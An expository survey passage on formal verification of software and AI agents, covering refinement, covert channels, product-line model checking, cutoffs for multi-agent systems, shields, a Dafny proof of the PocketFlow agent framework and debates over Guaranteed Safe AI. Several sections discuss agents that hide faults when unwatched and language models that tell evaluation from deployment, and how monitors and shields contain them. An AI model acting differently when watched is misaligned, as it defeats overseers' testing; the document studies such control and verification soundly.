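Ordinary software can also cause a leak like the one in the secret-bit system, whose specification might seem careless because it left the system free to copy the bit. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) gives an example that uses a stack, a store from which a program always removes the newest item first. The specification is an atomic stack, on which each operation happens in a single step. The implementation is a published design that stores the items in an array and refines the atomic stack.

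Three threads use the stack. The first adds 0 and later removes an item, and the second adds 1 and later removes an item. Once both additions have finished, the third thread adds 2 and then reads a secret bit. A scheduler decides which thread moves next and sees everything that has happened so far. Can the scheduler ensure that the item the first thread removes always equals the secret?

With the atomic stack, it can't. Suppose 0 went in before 1. If both removals happen before the third thread adds 2, their results are settled before any thread has read the secret. If at least one removal happens after 2 is added, the two threads get 1 and 2 in some order, so neither can match a secret of 0.

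With the array, a thread removes an item in two stages. It looks up where the items end, then walks back from there until it finds one. The scheduler pauses both removals after the first stage. The third thread then adds 2, which neither paused thread will see, and reads the secret. Whichever paused thread resumes earlier will get 1, and the other will get 0. Because the scheduler has seen the secret, it can pick the order that gives the first thread the value that matches the secret. No scheduler could produce this set of runs with the atomic stack, even though each run is possible there individually.

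Attiya and Enea's remedy is a stricter relation, strong observational refinement, which the array stack does not satisfy. For every program and every scheduler of the implementation, some scheduler of the specification must give the program exactly the same set of runs. The schedulers must be deterministic, meaning they settle every choice the stack leaves open. Because the sets are equal, any hyperproperty that the program has under every scheduler of the specification also holds under every scheduler of the implementation.

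They proved that strong observational refinement is equivalent to the existence of a forward simulation. Derrick and colleagues used the shared counter as a counterexample to show that the equivalence fails when infinite runs are included. They also proved that their repaired simulation is sufficient for strong observational refinement, but left open whether it is necessary.

Strong refinement doesn't help with the secret-bit specification. If a scheduler can see the bit and choose between 0 and 1, it can copy the bit, so the specification already fails to keep the secret. Counting this as a failure is right if an unknown agent will make that choice.

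Leaks of this kind occur in industrial designs too. In *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied message queues in ARINC 653, a standard for operating systems that keep programs in separate partitions. A secure and an insecure version of the send operation refine the same specification. The insecure one reveals to the sender when the receiver's queue is full, so the receiver can signal back by emptying its queue or leaving it full, even if the policy allows messages in one direction only.

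To exclude such channels, they require that each implementation step that reveals something match a specification step that also reveals something, and that the policy either permit both steps or forbid both. While doing the proofs, they found that two covert channels known from the single-core standard also exist in the multicore standard. They report that these proofs took little more work than ordinary refinement proofs.

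### Sorting the demands people make of AI systems

Small differences in wording decide whether an agent inherits a demand from its specification.

| Demand | Does every agent that meets the specification inherit it? |
|---|---|
| Never takes an action on a list | Yes |
| Eventually answers every request | Yes, if refinement covers infinite runs |
| Public behaviour never varies with the secret | Yes |
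| Every public behaviour stays possible whatever the secret is | No |
| Fails in at most 1 per cent of cases on average over all allowed runs | No |
| Fails with probability at most 1 per cent however the open choices are settled | Yes |
| Takes the same action in the same situation, watched or unwatched | Yes |
| Has the same range of possible actions, watched or unwatched | No |
| Leaves the user able to cancel at any time | No |

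In most of these cases, agents do inherit a stricter requirement, but it leaves the designer less freedom. For the failure rate, the stricter requirement is a bound on the worst case. The merged model of two MDPs described earlier gives such bounds, since its maximum covers every policy. For secrecy and watched behaviour, the specification has to fix what the agent does, which is feasible for a message queue but not for a general assistant. A language model that samples its words at random would fail this requirement even when it has nothing to hide, unless the requirement treated the random numbers as a public input.

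Someone who knows only an agent's specification should therefore assume that the agent makes each choice the specification leaves open in the way that is worst for the hyperproperty in question. To assume anything better, they have to examine the agent itself.

The secret-bit example also covers an agent that behaves differently when watched, with the bit being whether anyone is watching. Suppose a specification allows an agent either to report a fault or to hide it. One member of the family reports faults when watched and hides them when unwatched, and all its runs are allowed. If hiding faults is unacceptable, the simplest solution is to forbid it, because the prohibition is a trace property and holds in both settings. Comparing watched and unwatched behaviour matters when nobody can write down everything the agent must not do, because testers then have to use its watched behaviour as evidence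 of how it behaves unwatched.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, approaches the comparison from the environment's side. Let *Z* be everything the agent observes and *R* the regime, either evaluation or deployment. The mutual information *I*(*Z*; *R*) measures how much the observations reveal about the regime. If an agent's loss lies between 0 and *B*, the gap between its expected losses in the two regimes is at most

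*B* √(2 *I*(*Z*; *R*)).

For this to hold in general, the two regimes must be equally likely and the same loss must apply in both. The bound then covers every policy, including those of agents that try to deceive, because it depends only on how much information the environment's observations give about the regime. If they give none, the gap is zero for every agent.

The bound loosens quickly as the mutual information rises. At 0.02 nats, about 3 per cent of the maximum, the formula already allows a gap of 0.2*B*. At the maximum of about 0.69 nats, where the agent can tell the regimes apart perfectly, it gives 1.18*B*, which is vacuous because the gap can't exceed *B*. Santos-Grueiro adds that the mutual information is generally intractable to compute for long interactions, and cites experiments in which language models distinguished evaluation from deployment well above chance, even without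 explicit markers.

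## Can one check cover every variant of a system?

When a property depends on choices that a specification leaves open, a verifier has to examine the variants themselves. Checking them one at a time is impractical for large families. But variants of one system usually share most of their behaviour, and several methods save work by analysing the shared part only once.

### One model for a whole product line

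A featured transition system is a single model that describes all the products in a software product line. Each transition between states has a condition on features, and a product has the transition only if its features meet that condition. Deleting the transitions whose conditions a product doesn't meet leaves an ordinary model of that product.

*Abstract Family-based Model Checking using Modal Featured Transition Systems* (Dimovski, 2018) illustrates this with a vending machine. The machine always sells soda, and the manufacturer can add tea, a cancel button and free drinks in any combination, which makes eight variants. Suppose the machine must always eventually return to its starting state. One check of the shared model shows that the four variants with a cancel button violate this requirement and the other four satisfy it. All eight satisfy a weaker requirement, that the machine can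 always get back to its starting state, whether or not it does.

An ordinary model checker marks the states it has visited so that it doesn't search them twice. For each state, a family-based checker records the set of variants for which it has visited that state. If the search returns to the state, it continues only for variants not yet in the set.

How much time a family-based check saves depends on the family. Classen and colleagues, who introduced featured transition systems, found their check 2 to 38 times faster than checking each variant separately, as Olaechea, Fahrenberg and colleagues (2016) report in *Long-Term Average Cost in Featured Transition Systems*. Olaechea and colleagues had more mixed results when they computed the highest long-run average income for each variant of a taxi service and a similar average for the controller of a mine pump.

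| Family | Variants | One family check | Separate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi service, 3 features | 8 | 0.25 s | 0.27 s |
| Taxi service, 13 features | 8,192 | 308 s | 554 s |
| Mine pump | 4 | 292 s | 111 s |
| Mine pump, simplified model | 4 | 36 s | 9 s |

The mine pump has only four variants and they have little in common, so the family check's extra bookkeeping took more time than it saved. For the taxis, the family check took a little over half as long as the other method, but the time for both still grew exponentially, roughly doubling with each of the last few features.

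Dimovski merges a group of variants into one model. The model has "may" transitions, which at least one variant in the group has, and "must" transitions, which all of them have. If a property holds on every run that the may transitions allow, it holds on every run of every variant. To prove that a certain run exists in every variant, the verifier can use only must transitions. With these, it can check requirements such as "the user can always cancel", which a system doesn't automatically inherit from its specification.

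If the merged model fails a check, the cause may be a mixture of variants that no real product contains. The verifier then has to split the group and try again.

### Bounding a probability for every member

Andriushchenko and colleagues apply the same idea to families of MDPs whose members share states and actions but differ in their transition probabilities. For each action in each state, they group together the members in which the action has the same effect. The merged model, which they call a quotient MDP, contains one copy of the action for each group. Choosing a copy selects both an action and a group of members, so an ordinary model checker can treat the choice of member as part of the choice of action.

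The size of the quotient depends on how many different effects the actions have, not directly on the number of members in the family. In one test family, about 700,000 choices of action represent 94 million MDPs.

Let *Q* be the quotient, *M* any member, σ any policy and *T* a set of target states. Then

min P(*Q* reaches *T*) ≤ P(*M* reaches *T* under σ) ≤ max P(*Q* reaches *T*).

Both inequalities hold because the quotient can reproduce the behavior of any member under any policy by always choosing copies that belong to that member. It can also switch between members during a run, which no real member can do, so the bounds, though sound, may be too wide.

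For example, a made-up robot crosses two junctions at a site with two possible layouts. In layout 1, the chance of a collision is 10 per cent at the first junction and 1 per cent at the second. In layout 2, these figures are reversed.

| Model | First junction | Second junction | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout 1 | 10% | 1% | 10.9% |
| Layout 2 | 1% | 10% | 10.9% |
| Quotient, worst case | 10% | 10% | 19% |
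| Quotient, best case | 1% | 1% | 2% |

If the specification allows a collision probability of up to 20 per cent, the worst case proves both layouts acceptable in one calculation. If it allows only 1 per cent, the best case proves that neither is acceptable. A limit of 15 per cent lies between the two bounds, so the result is inconclusive.

The worst case combines the first junction from layout 1 with the second from layout 2, so the verifier puts these layouts into separate subfamilies and repeats the calculation. Each subfamily now has one member, so the bounds are exact, and 10.9 per cent is within the limit. For a large family, bounds on big subfamilies would ideally settle the question long before the verifier reaches single members, but at worst the number of splits approaches the number of members.

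### When the agent's choices are open too

Andriushchenko and colleagues look for policies that reach a good target, such as a desk. If the target is a collision instead, the same inequality means that no policy, in any member of the family, causes a collision with more than the stated probability. The guarantee therefore covers every agent as well as every environment in the family.

Suppose the specification also lets the robot drive fast at either junction, which doubles the chance of a collision there. The worst case in the quotient is now driving fast at two bad junctions, where the overall chance of a collision is 36 per cent. After a split, the worst case in each layout is 1 − 0.8 × 0.98, or 21.6 per cent. If the limit is 25 per cent, the specification can leave the robot's speed open, because every choice of speed keeps the risk below the limit.

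The guarantee covers the four ways of fixing a speed at each junction, and also policies that remember the past or act at random, because in a finite MDP these can't reach a target with higher probability than the best policy without memory. So it also applies to a learned policy that nobody has inspected, provided that the policy has no actions beyond those in the model. The bound does assume that the layout stays the same while the robot crosses. If the site could change from one layout to the other between junctions, the chance of a collision could reach the quotient's 36 per cent, which is over the limit.

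The bound also has to cover an agent that is trying to crash. The more actions the model allows, the closer the worst-case probability of a crash is likely to come to 100 per cent, where the bound no longer guarantees anything. The method works best when the available actions are already fairly harmless.

### One policy for many environments

A designer who can choose the policy needs a different calculation, because the quotient lets the same player choose both the action and the member. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also turn the family into a game. In each state, the designer picks an action, and then an opponent who has seen it picks the member in which it takes effect. In the earlier example with two MDPs, the quotient's maximum was 0.8, but the game's value is 0.6, so one fixed policy reaches the target with probability at least 0.6 in both.

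If the game's value is too low, a good policy may still exist, because the opponent can change members during a run, for example by moving the chair after seeing which way the robot turned. The algorithm therefore checks whether the quotient rules out success altogether and, if it doesn't, splits the family. The result is a tree that sorts the members into subfamilies, each with either one policy that works for all its members or a proof that none of them has a working policy.

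For the family of 94 million MDPs, the algorithm took less than 30 minutes to find 246 policies, at least one of which succeeds in each MDP. Solving the MDPs one by one covered only 3.7 per cent of them in 24 hours. A final step cut the number of policies from 637 to 246 by merging those that choose the same action in every state that both can reach.

The method did badly on a family in which a robot delivers coffee to four desks in unknown places. Visiting every cell in the room is a single policy that works in all of the roughly 7,000 members. Solving the game doesn't reveal this policy, because the opponent can always move a desk out of the robot's way. The algorithm solved about twice as many models as the family has members, and checking each member separately would have been about five times faster.

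The 246 policies also provide a weaker guarantee than the speed example. They include a known working policy for each environment, but the robot must still identify its environment, for instance by scanning the room, and then follow the right policy.

### Any number of agents

A swarm design may specify how each robot behaves but not how many robots there are. The design then describes an infinite family of systems, one for each number of robots, and no amount of splitting the family is enough to check them all. Parameterised verification is the task of proving a property for systems of every size.

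Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can solve this problem in general, even if every process has finitely many states. Guillou, Sangnier and Sznajder (2024), in *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols*, point out that the proof relies on processes having identities and communicating through a particular structure.

A later proof shows that even simple processes arranged in a ring can make a general check impossible. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues, 2013) considers identical processes in a ring that pass a token to each other. The token carries no message, but a process can choose whether to send it clockwise or anticlockwise, and which side to accept it from. Such a ring can simulate a two-counter machine, a very basic computer that can add one to a counter, subtract one, or test whether the counter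 is zero. These machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can always tell whether one will halt.

The process that starts with the token is the controller, and it runs the machine's program. Every other process stores one bit for each counter, and the value of a counter is the number of its bits that are set to 1. The controller selects a command by sending the token clockwise. Each full circuit moves the other processes to the next command in a fixed list. The controller then sends the token anticlockwise to execute the command. If the command is to add one, the token travels until it meets a process whose bit for that counter is 0. That process sets its bit to 1 and sends the token back. If the command is to test for zero, any process whose bit is 1 sends the token back, so the counter is zero only if the token completes the circuit.

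A ring of *n* processes can count up to *n* − 1, and if the program needs a higher number, the controlling process abandons the run without halting. A program that halts uses numbers only up to some finite maximum, so a large enough ring can run it to the end. The program therefore runs forever exactly when the controlling process never halts in any ring, whatever its size. Never halting is a safety property of a single process, and an algorithm that could always decide whether it holds for every ring size could also decide the halting problem.

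The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular systems or restricted classes of them. In one model with a shared register, covering every size is even easier than covering a single one. Guillou and colleagues cite Hague's result that whether a process can reach a given state in this model is decidable for an arbitrary number of processes but undecidable for a fixed number.

### Cutoffs

Some restricted classes of systems have a cutoff, which is a size where, if the property holds for all systems up to that size, it also holds for all larger ones. A finite check is then enough to verify the infinite family.

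Aminof and colleagues give cutoffs for rings in which a process can't choose where the token goes. If a property concerns every set of *k* processes, the cutoff is 2*k*. For example, "no two robots enter the workshop at the same time" concerns pairs, so *k* is 2 and the cutoff is 4.

Suppose 100 robots pass a token around a one-way ring, and we watch only robots 1 and 40. The token goes from robot 1 through 38 others to robot 40, then through another 60 back to robot 1. The unwatched robots affect the watched ones only by delaying the token, and one robot can delay it for as long as 38 or 60 can. We can therefore replace each group of unwatched robots with a single robot, which leaves a ring of four. If the watched robots are neighbours, one of the groups is empty, but a ring of four also contains neighbours. Every arrangement of two robots in a large ring therefore has a counterpart in a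 ring of four.

The argument holds only if the robots are identical and the token carries no information that a robot can choose. The property also can't count the system's steps, because counting them could distinguish a system of one robot from a system of 38. The figure of 2*k* also applies only to runs in which every robot keeps getting the token.

It also matters whether the property concerns *every* set of processes. One example is the claim that the ring contains two robots such that every other robot is next to one of them. It mentions three robots, which would suggest a cutoff of 6. The claim is true in a ring of 6, where two robots on opposite sides have all the others as neighbours, but false in a ring of 7, because two robots and their neighbours make at most six. Two of the researchers had earlier published 2*k* as the cutoff even for properties that mix "some" and "every" in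 this way, and the paper uses this example to correct the mistake.

Whether a cutoff exists can also depend on timing. Bloem, Jacobs and Khalimov (2014), in *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study*, note that if all processes move in lockstep, one of them can count the steps until the token returns and so learn the ring's size. A process could then satisfy a property in every ring of up to 1,000 processes and violate it in larger ones. They avoid the problem by requiring the property to hold even if processes take their steps at different times. With that requirement and some limits on inputs, the cutoff is 2 for properties of single processes and 4 for properties of pairs.

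Bloem and colleagues used these cutoffs to design a component as well as to check one. They wanted an arbiter that decides which device may use a chip's communication bus. Earlier tools had to generate a new arbiter for each number of devices, and both the generation time and the arbiter's size rose steeply with that number. Their method took about an hour to generate a component with 14 states, and a ring of such components can serve any number of devices.

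### When the cutoff is the number of agents named

*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) gives an even smaller cutoff for a class of multi-agent systems in which all agents are copies of one template. Each action is either joint, taken by all agents at once, or private, taken by one agent without changing the others. The cutoff for a property of every set of *k* agents is *k*.

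The proof compares *k* agents with a larger number *n*. If we watch only *k* of the *n* agents, we see a possible run of a system with just those *k*. Conversely, any run of *k* agents is possible in the larger system, because the extra agents can copy the first agent and so never hold up a joint action that it is ready for. So for properties that don't count steps, the extra agents don't change what the watched agents can do.

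In one example, each robot moves forward along its own track and has a sensor that can be off by one. It halts when the sensor shows 3 or more. The robot must not halt at position 0 or 1, and it must not leave the goal region (positions 2 to 4) once it has entered. Both requirements concern one robot at a time, so checking a single robot proves them for any number of robots.

The logic also covers what a robot knows, meaning what is true in every situation that it can't distinguish from its own. For example, when a robot halts, it knows that every other robot is in the goal region. This property concerns pairs of robots, and a check with two robots took under 0.1 seconds and showed that it holds for any number of them. The halted robot doesn't know that the others have halted, because their sensors may show different values. When Kouvaros and Lomuscio instead ran an ordinary model checker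 on larger and larger groups, it failed to build the model for 90 robots within an hour. Even if it had finished, the result would have applied only to groups of 90.

| How agents interact | Cutoff for a property of every set of *k* agents |
|---|---|
| Ring with a plain token, no choice of direction | 2*k* |
| Network in which any agent may pass the token to any other | *k* + 1 |
| Joint actions by all agents, private actions by one | *k* |
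| Two-way ring in which agents choose the direction | None, even when *k* is 1 |

The small cutoff applies only to a narrow class of systems. Robots that get in each other's way at a doorway fall outside it, because one robot's move affects one other robot in particular. Kouvaros and Lomuscio later studied richer kinds of interaction, for which a cutoff may not exist. Their procedure for these systems first tests for a cutoff and, if the test fails, stops without determining whether the property holds.

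### Searching without a cutoff

*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) does not use cutoffs. In its example, a cannon defends a position against robots that must pass through one of two waypoints. The cannon can close one waypoint with a pulse and fire at the other, and each shot is sure to hit at least one robot there. A single robot never gets through, but two moving together might, because the shot may hit only one of them. Someone who tested the defence against only one robot would wrongly conclude that it works.

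The method starts from a logical formula that describes the bad states, such as "some attacker has reached the target", without specifying the total number of attackers. It then works out a formula for the states from which one step leads to a bad state, then for those two steps away, and so on. At each stage it uses an SMT solver, which determines whether a formula about things like numbers and relations can be true. If a starting state satisfies one of these formulas, the system is unsafe for some number of agents. If a stage adds no new states before this happens, the system is safe for every number.

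The search could go on forever for some systems. Felli and colleagues prove that it stops if the conditions for taking actions and the description of the bad states obey a restriction on their form called locality. A user can check this restriction by reading the model. The method covers only safety, whereas the logic of Kouvaros and Lomuscio can also express liveness and knowledge.

A problem that an algorithm can solve may still be far too hard in practice. Guillou and colleagues study processes that can send a message to one other process or broadcast it to all. An algorithm can decide whether any number of such processes can reach a bad state, but the worst-case running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. If no process can both send and receive in the same state, checking whether one process can reach a given bad state takes polynomial time. This restriction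 is realistic, since it describes programs in which a suspended thread does nothing until another wakes it.

### Teams of neural networks

The agents in these examples are small, hand-designed machines. A neural network takes in real numbers, and if it has memory, it also carries a list of real numbers from one step to the next. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) verifies teams of such networks. Each agent may see only part of the environment, which can respond to the same actions in several ways.

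They assume that a finite set of linear inequalities, combined with "and" and "or", describes the whole system. This is true of networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Other networks need a linear approximation. Each ReLU unit has two modes, and a yes-or-no variable can record which one it is in. To find out whether a team can reach a bad state within ten steps, the verifier writes down the inequalities for all ten steps and passes them to a solver. Three agents with 100 units each could need 3,000 yes-or-no variables over those ten steps. Hosseini and colleagues reduce the number by first computing sound bounds on the states the system can reach, which often determine a unit's mode in advance.

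This problem is decidable for a fixed number of steps. For properties without a time limit, such as never entering a bad region, it is provably undecidable in general, but some cases can still be settled. A verifier can prove safety by finding a set of states that contains every starting state, contains no bad state, and cannot be left in any step. To find a violation that goes on forever, it can look for a run that returns to an earlier state, because the run can then repeat that loop. Tests on standard reinforcement learning environments included the first verified properties without a time limit for systems of this kind, and checks with a time limit ran up to ten times faster than before.

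The resulting guarantees cover every starting state and every response of the environment that the model allows, but each applies only to a fixed number of agents with fixed weights. Bounding all the weights that training could have produced is a separate problem. If developers verify a network in teams of three, five and seven, they have three separate results, none of which covers a team of four or eight. Success at several sizes may make the developers more confident, but they can't extrapolate to other sizes, as we saw with the ring property that held at 6 and failed at 7.

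Covering every size would require a cutoff, and using neural networks doesn't rule one out. Aminof and colleagues show that their ring cutoffs still hold when each process has infinitely many states. Whether a cutoff exists depends on how the agents interact. If copies of one network affected each other only by passing a plain token, and each could always pass it on eventually, checking a ring of four would cover every pair of agents in a ring of any size.

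Such a team would still be hard to verify, because the two sets of results are difficult to combine. The method for neural agents is guaranteed to give an answer only when the property covers a limited number of steps, such as "no collision within ten steps". But the ring theorem excludes properties that count the system's steps. To use both, the developers would have to prove safety for the ring of four without a step limit, and the neural method may not give an answer in that case.

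Most teams of neural agents wouldn't satisfy the conditions on interaction. When another drone joins a group that navigates by camera, every drone that can see it receives new observations, and its network may behave in ways with eight neighbours that it never does with seven. The agents must also be identical, so a team of models from separate training runs doesn't qualify, even if every run used the same procedure. Developers could meet the conditions by giving every agent the same weights and letting them exchange almost no information, but the team would lose much of the coordination that makes it useful.

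## Can the surrounding software make a guarantee hold for any agent?

An agent's decisions affect the world only when something carries them out, such as a motor controller or the program that executes a language model's commands. If that software blocks every dangerous action, nobody has to analyse the agent itself. The guarantee covers any agent behind the software, including one from a training run that went badly and one that is trying to do harm. The robot at the two junctions had a guarantee like this without any blocking, but only because all its actions were fairly harmless.

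### Shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to agents that learn by trial and error. A program called the shield sits between the agent and its environment. In one version, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before each decision. In the other, the agent chooses freely, and the shield replaces any unsafe choice with a safe one.

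An unsafe action may come long before any damage. A car heading for a cliff has to brake well before the edge, so the shield needs to know from which states safety is still possible. Alshiekh and colleagues treat this as a game. At each step, the environment produces an observation, which can be anything that a rough model of the environment allows, and then the system picks an action. The calculation starts with all states that are not themselves bad. It removes any state in which some possible observation would leave the system without an action that leads back into the set, and repeats this until no more states drop out. From each remaining state, the system can stay safe forever. Let *W* be the set of these states, and let δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) be the state that follows when the system takes action *a* in state *g* after observation *l*. The shield allows the actions

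{*a* : δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) ∈ *W*}.

Every action allowed in *W* keeps the run in *W*, and at least one action is always allowed there, whatever the observation. A run that starts in *W* therefore never leaves it, no matter how the agent chooses. If the run starts outside *W*, no shield can guarantee safety.

One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow could add 6 litres. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3. Between these limits, the agent can learn whatever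 filling pattern saves the most energy.

This guarantee holds for every agent in every environment that fits the rough model. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that a more permissive shield could not provide it. For each action the shield blocks, some environment that fits the model would make a violation possible after that action, whatever the agent did next. If the real tank departs from the model, for instance by filling at 3 litres a second, the guarantee no longer holds.

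The agent may never learn to avoid unsafe choices if the shield corrects them, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

### The four robots behind a shield

Suppose that going in situation C is dangerous, and engineers give the four-member robot family a shield that blocks that action. The property "stops in C" held only for members 1 and 2 before, and now it holds for all four. Members 3 and 4 still choose to go in C, but the shield makes them act like members 1 and 2.

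If going in is dangerous only when the robot does it in both C and D, the shield can be less strict. It lets the robot go in during whichever situation comes first, records this, and then blocks it from going in during the other. The table assumes that the robot meets C first.

| Member | Choice in C, D | Shield blocks going in C | Shield blocks going in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop, stop | stop, stop | stop, stop |
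| 2 | stop, go | stop, go | stop, go |
| 3 | go, stop | stop, stop | go, stop |
| 4 | go, go | stop, go | go, stop |

If each "go" is a delivery, the four robots make four deliveries without a shield, two with the strict shield and three with the other shield. The strict shield blocks member 3's only delivery, even though member 3 goes in only one of the two situations.

A shield with a coarser model of the environment blocks more safe actions. If going in C is dangerous only at night and the shield can't tell night from day, it must block going in C at all times. A shield also can't make a robot useful. Member 1 never delivers anything in C or D, and neither shield blocks any of its actions.

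The less strict shield also guarantees slightly less than the original property, which concerned what a robot would do in each situation, even if it never met both. The shield can act only on what has happened so far, so if someone clears the shield's record between runs, member 4 can go in C on one run and in D on the next.

### A proof that covers any language model

In May 2026, Moon and Varshney published what they believe is the first deductive verification of an agent framework, the software through which a language model acts. They chose PocketFlow, a minimal framework in which a developer lays out an agent's work as a graph of steps. A dispatch loop takes each action the model returns and follows the matching edge to the next step.

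The specification has three rules. The agent may read files only inside a given folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. Moon and Varshney verified these rules in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They replaced the language model with a function that has no body, so Dafny had to assume it could return any action. The proof therefore doesn't depend on how the model was trained or how capable it is.

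The proof is a refinement proof by forward simulation. It compares an abstract machine, which describes the rules, with a concrete machine, which describes the dispatch loop, and it has four parts:

1. The abstract machine obeys the rules for every possible sequence of actions.
2. The two machines start in matching states.
3. Whenever the concrete machine takes a step in response to an action, the abstract machine can take a matching step in response to the same action, and the two end in matching states again.
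4. If the abstract step obeys the rules, so does the concrete step.

For any agent and any run of the concrete machine, parts 2 and 3 let us build a matching abstract run, one step at a time, from the agent's own actions. The abstract run obeys the rules by part 1, so the concrete run does too by part 4. The argument also covers agents that choose at random, because it holds for each sequence of actions they might produce. If an agent asks for something forbidden, the framework rejects the request and nothing happens.

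The language models that wrote the specifications and proofs used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run. Dafny took at most 2.5 seconds to check each path through the dispatch loop.

Moon and Varshney call a property boundary-enforceable if it depends only on the action, its arguments, the resulting event and the state of the system. Bans on unapproved payments, file deletions or network connections can take this form. Honesty isn't boundary-enforceable, because judging it requires interpreting what the model wrote. If an agent sends an email with an approved tool, the proof guarantees that the tool was approved, but the email may still contain false statements.

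The guarantee also assumes that the agent has no other way to affect the outside world. It does not cover direct Python calls, operating-system bugs or hardware faults. Dafny compiles the verified code into Python. Moon and Varshney tested the compiled code on a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, but no proof covers its timing or its behaviour when several processes run at once. They recommend also running the framework inside a sandbox, to limit the damage from anything the proof does not cover.

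### Why the larger family is easier to verify

The PocketFlow proof covers every sequence of actions, including sequences that no real model would produce. This is even broader than covering every policy an agent might generate, and Foster warns that proofs over all such policies may be intractable or vacuous. That warning could seem to count against the PocketFlow proof.

The larger family is easier to handle because it is easier to describe. Nobody can say exactly which policies a language model might generate, but the list of actions that PocketFlow accepts is short and fixed. Foster also recommends enforcing important rules outside the generator, in a small trusted mechanism such as a monitor or a budget limit, so that verifiers need to check only that mechanism.

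His worry applies again if the interface is too broad. If a framework's only action is "run this command" and the command can be anything, a proof that the agent did nothing except run commands is true but useless. Moon and Varshney accept this and say the strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow an interface the framework's developer chooses. PocketFlow's interface has four kinds of action, and it is not yet known whether the method will work for commercial frameworks with dozens.

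### When refusing is not enough

PocketFlow can safely reject any forbidden request because a rejected request has no effect. But refusing to open a water tank's valve can let the tank run dry, so the shield needed a model of the water flow.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* extends this approach to AI systems in general. It uses a world model to describe what an AI system's outputs would cause and a safety specification to state which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The approach doesn't depend on how the AI was built. If the verifier checks each output before anything acts on it, the guarantee covers any AI that might have produced the output, but a check of one trained controller covers only that controller, though perhaps in many environments.

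The paper ranks world models by how trustworthy they are. Near the bottom is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Higher up are models that human experts have fully audited, and then models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics. The top level needs no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, the paper suggests modelling a set of actions each person might take and requiring safety for every action in the set, as the shield does for the tank's outflow.

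ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to build such systems. In symbols, the guarantee that Dalrymple asked for in the original thesis, over an infinite family *I* of starting conditions, is

P(unsafe course of events | *C*) ≤ *p* for every *C* in *I*.

This is stricter than a bound on the average. If a system always fails in one of a hundred equally likely conditions and never in the others, its average failure rate is 1 per cent, but the formula holds only if *p* is 1. Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI act only within verified limits. Frontier models would help experts write the world model and search for proofs, and a separate, formally verified program would check the proofs.

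In late 2025, ARIA dropped the part of the programme for developing the machine-learning capabilities, because it expected many of them to arrive soon anyway (ARIA, 2025). In the programme's second thesis, from May 2026, its new director, Nora Ammann, reports that £18 million moved to tools for AI-assisted modelling and verification. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, where the world model can be simplest, but ARIA still hopes to certify physical systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup.

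### What if the world model is wrong?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified software on the Perseverance Mars lander, but the proof covered only software bugs. Dickson cites one estimate that software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Threats that involve human bodies or minds would be much harder to model than a landing, and nobody could measure their starting conditions in enough detail.

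Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that if a proof relies on a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that networks with billions of weights are far too large to verify. Network size is a serious problem for proofs about a trained controller, but it doesn't affect the PocketFlow proof, which doesn't involve the weights.

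*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that an inexact model can still support a guarantee. For example, a model can be used to show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature or including every starting condition. This is a good answer to the demand for a perfect simulation, but a weaker one to Hatfield-Dodds, because someone still needs evidence that the real temperature can't reach 50. Widening the limits makes the model more likely to be right, but it also means the verifier has to forbid more, just as the coarse shield had to block going in C by day.

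*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also argues that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI that could reliably carry out complicated harmful plans would need to predict their effects. This argument is insufficient because a guarantee requires a model that covers every plan the verifier might approve, not just good predictions about one successful plan.

A more practical defence is to rely on the model only for a short time. With an error probability of one in a thousand per step, shortening the run from a thousand steps to ten raises the lower bound on the probability of staying safe from 37 to 99 per cent. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design in which a monitor checks about two steps ahead. If the advanced controller is about to enter a state from which a simpler backup controller could not recover, the backup takes over. This is in effect a shield,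 with *W* as the set of states from which the backup can recover. A monitor can also switch to the backup when observations stop matching the model, but this helps only if the mismatch appears while recovery is still possible.

### Harm through permitted outputs

A chatbot can do harm with ordinary text, which its software must let through. Dickson points out that someone checking an answer for misinformation would have to predict who will read it and what they will do with it. Even a true statement can mislead when someone takes it out of context.

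*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that a rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. A rule against advice that the AI believes to be harmful would need a reliable way to find out what the AI believes. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the approach is not promising for chatbots, and recommends it for problems such as managing electrical grids and supply chains.

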